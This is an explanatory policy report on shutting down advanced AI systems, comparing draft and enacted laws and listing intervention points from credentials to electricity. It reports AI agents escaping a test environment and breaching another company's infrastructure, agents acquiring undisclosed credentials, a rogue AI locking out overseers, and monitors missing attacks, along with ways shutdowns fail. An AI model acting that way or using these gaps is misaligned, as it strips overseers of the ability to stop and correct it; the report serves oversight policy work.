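# Shutdown capability for advanced AI systems, and what checklist-style safety requirements change

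## What does it mean to shut down an AI system?

Shutting down an AI system means stopping it from running. An operator can cut power to its computers, close the accounts through which people reach it, or withdraw it from service permanently. Shutdown is often routine. On one of Amazon's cloud services, a user picks "Shut down model" from a menu, and a model left idle for two hours shuts down automatically, according to the AWS help page *Shut down models*.

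The meaning of "shutting down" an AI system began to matter more in 2026, after AI systems under test broke into another company's computers and the US government used an export rule to force two models offline. Legislators responded with proposals such as the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to stop them. Such a rule can be stated in one line, but how to comply with it depends on what an AI system physically is and which of several acts "shutdown" refers to.

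### Weights, copies and agents

When it isn't running, a large AI model is a file containing an enormous set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Developers train a model by having computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model's outputs fit the data and goals the developer has chosen. The file does nothing on its own, but anyone who has it can copy it and run it elsewhere. Some companies keep their weights private, while others publish them. Publication is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

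Running a trained model to produce outputs or actions is called inference. The operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips and feeds in text. A popular model gets more requests than one group of chips can handle, so the operator loads the same weights onto many machines and divides the requests among them. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and data centres, describes how operators send different conversations to different machines, depending partly on which machine already holds the earlier text in memory. When a news story reports that "the model" did something alarming, it was usually one copy, or one group of copies, out of a great many. The number of copies that operators can run is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall.

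An agent is a model with the means to act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as an AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment (for example, by creating files, acting on the web or delegating work to other agents) with little or no human oversight. One agent session can start many short-lived sub-agents, each with a fresh context.

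When shutting down an AI system, the parts around the model matter as much as the model. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model only produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account sends the message. That program uses credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts and services, which often stay valid long after a conversation ends. Whatever the agent created with them, such as a rented server or a scheduled task, often remains too.

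### Four things that go by the name of shutdown

Shutting down an AI system means quite different things in different papers. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early guide to incident response for AI developers, lists four actions under "shutdown": pulling a model from the market, cutting power to the part of the data centre that hosts it, decommissioning it (which can include destroying the data), and barring its return until an independent review approves it. The "off-switch" in *Beyond Training* (2026) ranges from slowing down a customer's access to terminating the whole platform. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) applies the term "shutdownability" to the training of models as well as their use.

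Most of this comes down to four acts:

- Stopping inference: the running copies of the model produce no more outputs.
- Ending user access: the operator closes the accounts and connections through which outsiders use the model.
- Halting training: the developer stops the computation that is producing or improving a model.
- Securing or deleting the weights: the developer locks the file away so that nobody can load it without permission, or destroys every copy it holds.

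A hypothetical case shows how much these differ. A small software company pays an AI developer for a coding agent and gives it an account with a cloud provider so it can rent servers and test its code. One night the agent gets a task badly wrong. It rents forty servers and leaves a script on one of them that deletes customer records every hour.

Suppose the developer stops inference. The agent stops writing code, but the forty servers stay on and the script keeps deleting, because it runs without the AI model. The weights are still on the developer's disks and can be loaded again, and the developer continues training its next model in another building.

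If the developer only ends user access, the software company and every other customer lose their agents, but the developer's own staff can still run as many copies as they like. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that the agents were taking part in an internal test, so closing every customer account at OpenAI would not have affected them.

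Halting training matters for a model that is still being trained, but it makes no difference to the coding agent that night, because the agent runs on weights that the developer finished months ago. Deleting the weights can be slow to take effect, even though it sounds like the most final of the four actions. A machine that has already loaded the weights into memory may keep running the model after someone erases the stored file, at least until the machine restarts. Deletion also doesn't remove copies that other people hold.

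None of the four closes the cloud account. To stop the script, the software company or its cloud provider has to revoke the agent's credentials and switch off the servers. The AI developer may not know the account exists. Tools for this job are already on sale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

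The AI Kill Switch Act has the same ambiguity. It lists "stop inference", "terminate user access" and "shut down" as separate items, but it doesn't define "shut down" or mention training. The term can hardly mean deletion, because a company under an emergency order would have to preserve the weights. In *Deployment Corrections*, by contrast, a shutdown can include destroying the weights.

### Capability, authority and acceptance

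Even if everyone agrees on what counts as shutting down an AI system, whether it happens depends on three separate things. Shutdown capability is the technical and organisational means to stop the system from running. Shutdown authority is the legal power to order that stop. Shutdown acceptance is the system's tendency not to resist or avoid being stopped.

Public argument tends to conflate acceptance, capability and authority. In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu warns that AI systems can "resist human intervention" (acceptance). He then says that they must have kill switches (capability) and that the federal government needs "clear authority" to shut down rogue models. All three concerns are reasonable, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other two.

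Critics mix them as well. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), begins with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. The scene is frightening because the system resists, but the failure is one of capability, since somebody left the passwords where the system could change them. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's "kill switch for frontier AI" concerns authority rather than a device. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he was writing about the Commerce Department's use of export-control law.

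In real cases, authority, capability and acceptance do not always occur together. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models. The department was exercising authority, though the legal basis is still in dispute. Anthropic lacked the capability to apply the order selectively because it could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez describes another case, from a study of agents on a messaging platform, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because someone had changed a display name to match the owner's. The agent fully accepted the order even though the person giving it had no authority.

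Some broader evidence suggests that what is missing when a system isn't stopped varies with the type of harm. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, of which 1,213 remained after screening. In roughly 80 percent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. These proportions are somewhat uncertain because language models classified the incidents, but a law that only granted authority to stop systems would probably fail to address many of the agent cases.

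The three interact. A model's refusal to stop is only output until a program acts on it, and people can halt that program as they would any other conventional software. A system's acceptance of shutdown therefore matters most where the system can reach its own controls or persuade the person who holds them not to use them.

### Contained models

A contained model runs only on hardware, networks and accounts that its operator controls, as in a test environment. Such a model should be easy to shut down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems that stay inside data centres as "relatively technically straightforward". Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in September 2026 that "you literally unplug a cable" (*What even is an AI kill switch?*).

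An AI system is harder to shut down once it can act on other people's machines. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, gave the example of an AI that spreads a computer worm. Defenders would have to interrupt every copy of the worm at once, "device by device by device". Published weights are an intermediate case because anyone can download them, but running them at scale still takes specialised chips, which are mostly in large central clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* treats those clusters as a concrete point of intervention. A true peer-to-peer network, which spreads the work over many people's machines, might have no such point.

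Containment describes a model's surroundings at a given moment. The same weights can be contained in a laboratory and uncontained on a customer's network, and the operator may not notice the change. OpenAI had meant to isolate its 1,200 agents even from one another. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own test. In *AI Kill Switches* (November 2026), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji single out this situation, where an agent has escaped without the deployer's knowledge, as one that may need several broad interventions and extensive coordination.

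Even completely shutting down an AI system may come too late to prevent the consequences of its actions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it takes part in. According to the paper, the "just switch it off" argument works if people can spot the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt it without causing something worse. The hourly deletion script fails the second condition for the AI developer, but not for the cloud provider.

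### Two ways to write the same rule

A checklist-style requirement is a rule that a company satisfies by showing that listed items exist or that someone did them, whatever their effect. A performance requirement is a rule that a company satisfies only with a measured result. Here are both, for the same hazard:

> The developer has a shutdown procedure.

> The developer stops all copies within ten minutes, and shows this by test.

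A company can meet the checklist version with a document that nobody has tested. If the document doesn't change the risk, the company is just box-ticking. The performance version is harder to fake because someone has to time the shutdown. The company also has to work out beforehand how many copies exist, whose machines they are on, and who is available to give the order.

The checklist version is still useful, because writing a procedure can show a company that no one holds the right password. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks the paperwork comes first. He told Hall, of companies facing an emergency, "If they don't have the right policies, they have no prayer." A developer can also evade a measured test. If it tests only the copies it knows about, it can pass in nine minutes while another copy runs on a machine missing from its inventory.

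The shutdown clause thus raises two questions. The first, mainly an engineering question but partly a legal one, is what the clause would have to mean in practice, including at which points someone could stop a running system, who could do it, and how far anyone can rely on shutting down a model that is supposed to be contained. The second is when filling in any written list of safety requirements changes what companies build and deploy, and when it only produces paperwork.

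Shutdown is a good test of the general question because the result is unusually easy to observe. Copies of a model either keep producing outputs or stop, and the time they take to stop is measurable. Companies also have little reason to practice shutdown between emergencies, since a full drill interrupts service to paying customers, so a procedure that exists only on paper could go unnoticed for years. If written requirements produce only paperwork even here, where checking is comparatively easy, they are unlikely to work for vaguer duties such as "assess catastrophic risk". But success with shutdown would be much weaker evidence that they work for those duties.

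## What do laws and commitments say about being able to shut a model down?

As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States requires the developer of a powerful AI model to be able to shut it down. European law has a stop-button clause, but it applies to particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and not to the large models those uses rely on. The only proposals that would directly require developers to be able to shut down those models are a California bill that the governor vetoed, a federal bill still in committee, and a set of recommendations that no legislator has turned into a bill.

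The wording of these texts still matters because whoever drafts the next shutdown law will probably start from them. They differ on what has to stop and whose copies of the model are covered, and most have no requirement for how quickly a shutdown must happen.

### SB 1047 and its "full shutdown"

The most exact definition is in SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a covered model, meaning one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million.

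The bill defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of the training of a covered model, of the model, and of all its derivatives. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies with modest further training, and copies combined with other software, so a developer could not comply by stopping only one copy. The definition covered two of the four acts called shutdown, stopping inference and halting training, but it did not require anyone to delete the weights.

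The shutdown duty covered the model and its derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer", and the bill did not define control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured open-source programmers that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". Copies of published weights on other people's machines were therefore outside the duty. It is less clear whether the duty covered a copy that a cloud company hosts under licence, because the developer may be able to end the contract but have no technical means of stopping the machine.

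A separate clause partly closed that gap. It applied to operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed would reach the 10^26 threshold in under twelve days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to implement "written policies and procedures" for acquiring the ability to promptly shut down the resources on which the customer trained or ran its models. This is the only clause among the American texts that gives the owner of the hardware an off switch, but the duty it imposes is closer to paperwork than the developer's own duty is.

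SB 1047 also required more proof of compliance than its successors. Each developer would have needed a written protocol detailing when it would carry out a full shutdown, and a senior employee responsible for making sure staff followed it. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed an annual statement. But the bill did not require anyone to test the shutdown, so whether a developer had to run a drill or only show a diagram might have depended on the auditor.

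A first violation could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, a maximum of at least $10 million, but only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer lacked a shutdown switch but this had not yet led to harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general's main remedy would have been a court order.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes his veto message, in which he declined to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He was objecting to the bill's whole approach, not to the shutdown clause in particular. However, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, counts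 that clause among the bill's most controversial provisions.

### Two voluntary texts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included an older and much vaguer shutdown item in its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. The framework is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The item calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and for people who know they are responsible for doing so.

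The NIST item is broad enough to fit a hospital's triage software or a bank's fraud detector as well as a large language model, so it leaves each organisation to decide what counts as deactivated and how quickly deactivation must happen. Because a shutdown mechanism is of little use if no one on duty has the authority to use it, the item also treats assigning that responsibility as part of the capability, which the later bills mostly do not.

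The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, do not require signatories to be able to shut a model down, although headlines at the time called one of the promises a "kill switch". The companies committed to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. This promise covers only the decision to develop or deploy, so a company could keep it in full and still have no quick way to stop a model it found to be dangerous after release. CSIS counts 20 signatories and ranks the commitments among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared.

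### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring a literal off switch. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that human overseers can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state".

Whether a system is "high-risk" depends on what it is for, so a large general-purpose model does not qualify merely by being capable. The category covers AI for hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, along with safety components of products the EU already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices.

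Suppose a recruitment firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants using a large language model. Under Article 14, an employer using the tool must be able to halt the ranking. The underlying model continues to serve everyone else, and its developer does not need its own means of stopping it. Even theduty to let the employer halt the ranking applies only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The recruitment firm, as the provider, must describe its oversight measures in the technical documentation and assess the system's conformity with the Act before selling it, which is more proof than most of the American texts require.

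The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date this duty would start to apply to most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them, to allow time for the technical standards companies would use to comply.

### What American states enacted instead

After the veto, the same senator, Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that initially had no shutdown requirement. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed an amendment that would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The committee stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only", so a developer without that ability could have complied by saying so.

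The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, does not mention shutdown. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk, including how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A developer can describe that approach at length without stating whether it can shut down its own model.

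The law may still have some indirect effect because it requires developers to follow their own frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. If a developer promises in its framework to stop a model within an hour, California can penalize it for failing to do so. But developers choose whether to make that promise, and their lawyers might advise against it because of the penalties.

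New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require published frameworks and incident reports. CSIS found no kill switch requirement in either law, or in a similar bill pending in Michigan. Illinois adds mandatory outside evaluation, so an evaluator there might at least examine whatever a company has written about shutdown. Both laws take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

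CSIS, whose analysis ran through June 2026, concluded that the kill switch had "lost traction" and that requirements for one did not appear to have much support among stakeholders. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and within days the idea of a kill switch was before Congress again.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. Lieu's office argued that no existing rule required developers of advanced AI models to keep a working ability to intervene, and cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported one. The bill would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge, acting through its cybersecurity agency.

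A company is covered only if the technology took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, and earned the company and its affiliates at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. The company must also operate the technology, or a system that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a hosted service or similar connection. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial offerings are exempt.

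These definitions have some odd consequences:

- A software company that builds a very successful product on someone else's model could be covered, because it operates a system that incorporates the technology. It could cut its own connection to the model, but it could not stop inference on the developer's machines.
- A developer that only publishes weights, with no hosted service, would probably escape.
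- A newly released model has no revenue from the previous year. Unless the department treats successive versions as one technology, the newest models could be the last to come under the rule.

The department could fix some of this, because it would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account how companies make weights available.

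A covered company would have to maintain the technical capability to stop inference, terminate user access, "shut down" the technology, and suspend a particular "account, user, or use pattern" that the company or the department has identified as a risk. It is not yet clear what "shut down" means here. The last requirement is the most precise and possibly the most demanding. Closing an account is routine for any online service, but cutting off a pattern of use means recognising it across many accounts, some of whose users may be trying to disguise it. Anthropic lacked a selective control of this general kind in June 2026, so it withdrew its two models from everyone.

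The bill also lists milder measures, meant to match the response to the severity and urgency of the risk. The company could slow the rate of inference, limit users' access or the computing power allotted to the model, disable one capability, suspend the system, or move an operation that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The last option is important if a hospital or a power company relies on the model. The sponsors present this graduated framework as one of the bill's main features. In the text of the U.S. House of Representatives, however, the department must require the four basic actions but only has to consider requiring the graduated framework.

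The deadlines are also in an awkward order. The department must issue its binding rule within 90 days of enactment, but it has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a covered technology. Companies could therefore be under a duty to "shut down" their technology up to three months before the government has described a good way to do it.

Enforcement relies on a civil penalty of up to $2 million for each day of violation, with a higher maximum for disobeying an emergency order. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, less than the maximum daily penalty. For a company with ten times that revenue, the maximum is about 15 percent of daily revenue. When setting the amount, the department must consider the company's good faith and whether it disclosed the violation itself.

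The cure clause softens this considerably. If a company corrects a trivial violation, or a technical defect that led to a violation, within 30 days of discovering it, the bill does not count it as a violation. There is a decent argument for this, since engineers who find a fault in a shutdown system should want to report and fix it, and an immediate fine would discourage them from looking. But the 30 days start at discovery, and the bill doesn't require anyone to test. If a company never runs a drill and its switch fails in a real emergency because of a technical defect, the company has arguably just discovered the defect and has 30 days to repair it. The clause applies to violations "of this section", which on a literal reading includes failures to carry out an emergency order.

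The bill also doesn't require a company to prove anything before an emergency. After an emergency order, the company must confirm that it has complied, and the department must verify this by audit, inspection or other forensic review. The department could use its subpoena powers to investigate earlier, and it might write a testing duty into its rule, but the bill doesn't direct it to do either. The public would learn little either way, because the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws.

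The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, although Lieu's office presents it as a response to that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives two reasons. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside a test. Broadband Breakfast also reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, and the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

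The second obstacle may be smaller than it looks, because the bill defines covered technology by development cost alone and mentions the offer to third parties only in its definition of a covered company. A company that qualifies through one released model might therefore need the shutdown capability for its expensive unreleased models too. The testing exemption is harder to get around. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that an agent inside another company's servers has left that environment. The company would answer that "other structured testing" has no such condition. Adding a sentence to the bill about agents that escape from tests would settle the question.

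In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its prospects have improved since November 18, when House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. If Congress doesn't, the bill lapses in early January and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's second attempt

Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18, two years after vetoing SB 1047. It directed the state's Government Operations Agency to advise on changes to AI safety law by mid-November. One item was a mandatory kill switch for the most advanced models, subject to continual checks by an independent organisation. This would require more proof than SB 1047 and much more than the federal bill, because the organisation would have to verify that the switch works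 and keep verifying it as the model and the machines around it change.

The agency's answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Official and press accounts describe its shutdown recommendation a little differently. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols to shut down their models if needed". A CalMatters story published by Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), reports that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate the ability to shut models down in emergencies. Legislators would need to choose between these requirements. A verifier can approve a protocol by reading it, but a demonstration requires someone to shut a model down while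 someone else watches.

Either version depends on verifiers whom companies can't pressure. Rif Saurous, of the evaluation nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so that the work continues. The report recommends licensing verification organisations, and suggests that state officials could assign them to companies instead of companies hiring their own. Building this system will take time, since Newsom's order gives the agency until May 1, 2027 just to publish the criteria by which such organisations can apply.

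The report also recommends that state officials have the power to order an emergency shutdown. None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". If a statute granted only that authority, the state could order a shutdown that the company might not be able to carry out.

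Congress might also limit what California can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Shutdown isn't on that list as Broadband Breakfast reports it, but requiring outside verifiers to check the shutdown switch could plausibly count as a third-party audit. On November 19, Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand.

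### The texts side by side

A dash means that the text sets no requirement about being able to shut a system down.

| Text and status | What must stop | Whose copies count | How fast | What proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (2023, voluntary) | AI systems that depart from their intended use | The organisation's own | — | — |
| Seoul commitments (2024, voluntary) | — | — | — | — |
| SB 1047 (2024, never in force) | Training, the model and its derivatives | Those "controlled by a developer"; separately, customers' models on large clusters | "Promptly" | Yearly outside audit and a signed statement |
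| EU AI Act, Article 14 (start date August 2026, delay proposed) | A single high-risk system | The one the deployer is using | — | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 (state laws) | — | — | — | — |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026, in committee) | Inference, user access, flagged accounts and patterns, the technology itself | The covered company's | — | None before an emergency order; afterwards, confirmation and a federal check |
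| California recommendations (2026, no bill yet) | Models, in an emergency | Those of large developers | — | A demonstration or a verified protocol |

The speed column has the fewest entries. Its only entry is "promptly", from a bill that never took effect, and no text gives a number of minutes or hours. If a script is deleting customer records every hour, "promptly" could mean before the next deletion or by the next working day, and lawyers could defend either reading. The Kill Switch Act applies "as soon as practicable" to other steps a company takes after receiving an order (preserving the weights, notifying users and confirming that it has complied), but it sets no speed for the stop itself.

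The column for copies is fuller, but apart from SB 1047's clause on computing clusters, every entry covers only systems that the company already runs or supplies. Nobody has a duty to stop a copy that has been stolen or that a stranger has downloaded. That may be reasonable, since a law can't usefully demand the impossible, but a company could comply fully while the same weights continued to run elsewhere.

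The table leaves out the rented servers and working passwords that an agent leaves behind, because the texts barely address them. The European phrase "in a safe state" comes closest, since it concerns the condition a system is in when it stops, as well as whether it stops. But it applies to hiring tools and medical devices, not to a general-purpose coding agent with a cloud account.

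## At which points can a running AI system be stopped?

People can stop a running AI system at seven main points, from a single password to the electricity supply, and no company controls all of them. Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) call these points intervention levels. Each has an "intervention owner", whoever has the technical control to carry out a stop. The owner may be neither the model's developer nor the company using it.

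*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) is a Brown University white paper on how the US government could stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It arranges similar measures as a ladder of six rungs and gives reasons why each might fail. The table combines the two accounts and fills in some details.

| Point | Who controls it | What the action stops | What else it affects | What defeats it |
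|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account or credential | Whoever issued it, such as a cloud provider or the agent's user | Anything the agent does with that login | Very little | Logins nobody knows about |
| Application | The company running the program around the model | Turning the model's output into actions | Other users of that program | A replacement program, or scripts already running elsewhere |
| Model service | The developer, or a company hosting the model for it | Inference for one customer or for all | Up to every product built on the model | Copies on other people's machines |
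| Cloud machines | The cloud provider and its customer | The rented servers and all programs on them | The customer's other work | Accounts with another provider |
| Data centre | The building's operator | Every machine in a rack, room or building | Other tenants | An operator who is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Network | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Traffic in and out, while the model keeps running | Everyone sharing the connections | One missed connection |
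| Electricity | The utility or grid operator | Supply from the grid | Other tenants, possibly neighbours | Backup power |

The order is only approximate, because a single point can allow both narrow and broad actions. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and that hardware can be disconnected one chip or a whole data centre at a time. Unplugging one rack might inconvenience a single company, while a developer that switches off its model service could interrupt thousands of products. A law requiring responders to work down the list in order would sometimes force them to do more damage than necessary.

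### Finding the system first

All of these measures depend on someone noticing a problem and tracing it to particular machines or accounts. Feldgoise and colleagues write that responders have to work out where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who controls that action and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Refineries and chemical plants have had emergency shutdown systems for decades, but their engineers know in advance where the plant is and which conditions are hazardous.

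After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI changed its procedure to pause suspicious activity by default. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Responders must then pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reports. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, although OpenAI made the claim already knowing what the incident looked like.

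Operators can't stop an attack they haven't noticed, and monitoring can miss attacks. In a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported testing its monitor on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Anthropic had designed these attacks specially for the test, so the monitor might do better against ordinary misbehaviour.

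### Accounts, applications and the model service

The coding agent that rented forty servers and left a script deleting customer records illustrates the narrowest measures. If the software company revokes the agent's cloud login, the agent can't rent a forty-first server, and no one else loses anything. But an agent with one valid login can often create others. Colgan and colleagues report that agents in testing have already acquired and used credentials, tokens and accounts that their operators did not know about. The software company therefore needs a complete list of logins, and it can't rely on the agent to supply one.

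The application, which engineers often call a harness, is the program that carries out the model's requests. If the company running the harness switches it off, the model may go on producing text, but the text has no effect. Only that program's users lose service. This works well for accidents, but less well against someone deliberately misusing the model, because a basic harness is a short program and they can write another.

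For deliberate misuse of a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest several other measures, including blocking the user's internet address and restricting access to the model service. The company running the service can cut off one customer or all of them. Cutting off one is usually enough if the company can identify the attacker. If it can't, it must either leave the attacker connected or interrupt every business that relies on the model. Cutting off access does not affect a copy running on someone else's machines.

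### Cloud machines, data centres and networks

A cloud provider can switch off a customer's rented servers, or suspend the whole account, without the customer's help. This finally stops the coding agent's hourly deletions, but it may also take down the customer's website and payroll. The provider often can't tell which of a customer's programs belong to an AI agent, so somebody has to give the provider an account name or an address. If the agent has opened an account with a second provider, it can keep running there.

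The operator of a data centre can disconnect a rack, a room or the whole building. RAND's Michael Vermeer considers a local cutoff trivial but told Hall that a worldwide one would be "an almost impossible thing to do". Big commercial models already run in several data centres at once, according to *How to kill a rogue AI*, so even an ordinary shutdown involves more than one building.

The number of buildings that would have to be shut down depends on whether the aim is to stop training or inference. Training one of the most powerful models takes a huge number of chips working on the same computation for weeks or months, and a site like that is hard to hide. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, and a single server with eight 192-gigabyte chips could hold it in memory with half a terabyte to spare.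 That server could run an agent, though it couldn't handle a million customers.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that many more sites could run a dangerous system than could have trained it, and that these sites are smaller and harder to spot. An inspector with a complete list of giant training clusters could miss most of the places where a copy might be running.

If a data centre's operator won't cooperate, the authorities could try to isolate the building by getting internet carriers, and the exchanges where carriers swap traffic, to disconnect it. The model would keep running, but it could no longer send email, move money or copy itself to another site. Colgan and colleagues doubt that this would work quickly, because many private companies control the connections and missing even one is a problem. Isolation also would not stop copies or scripts that the agent has already placed elsewhere.

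In a RAND paper, Vermeer also explored three responses to the extreme case of a rogue AI that has already spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, setting off an electromagnetic pulse at high altitude, and deploying specialised AI against the rogue system. The first two would do enormous harm to everyone who depends on computers, so they make sense only if the alternative is worse.

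### Why cutting the power might not work

Colgan and colleagues put cutting electricity on the last rung of their ladder because it is the least precise and most costly response, and they call it "at best a weak backstop". They found no lawful way for US officials to do it quickly, and engineers design data centres to survive a power cut.

The Brown paper cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and on-site backup power kept them running. Grid authorities have described several events of this kind in Virginia, which has an unusually dense cluster of data centres. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a failed lightning arrestor caused a fault on a transmission line. The line's automatic controls kept trying to reconnect it, which produced six voltage dips within 82 seconds. Although the longest dip lasted only 66 milliseconds, about 1,500 megawatts of data centre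 demand left the grid. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, found in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that the data centres' own controls, rather than the utility's equipment, had disconnected all of it.

When the voltage dips, an uninterruptible power supply, typically a bank of batteries with switching electronics, takes over at once. The batteries last only long enough to cover a short disturbance or to start a backup generator, which then powers the site. Some data centres instead use a spinning flywheel with a clutch that starts a diesel engine. Some also have controls that count the dips and, after about three in a minute, move the site to backup power until someone reconnects it to the grid by hand. In the 2024 event, roughly 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip or so and did not return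 for hours.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took one power line in northern Virginia out of service. Data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power in two waves. That was almost 4 percent of demand on the grid run by PJM, the regional operator, and the largest event of its kind there. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. The grid could therefore probably cope with the sudden loss of one rogue data centre, which removes one worry about cutting the power. But a cut might achieve little, because the data centre could switch to backup power as these did.

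Data centres can keep computing on backup power for days without the grid. After a fire at a substation in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025, the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb, in *Data Centers and Outages*. The US Energy Department has also asked data centres to use backup generators during a heatwave, to free up grid power for air conditioning on the East Coast (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

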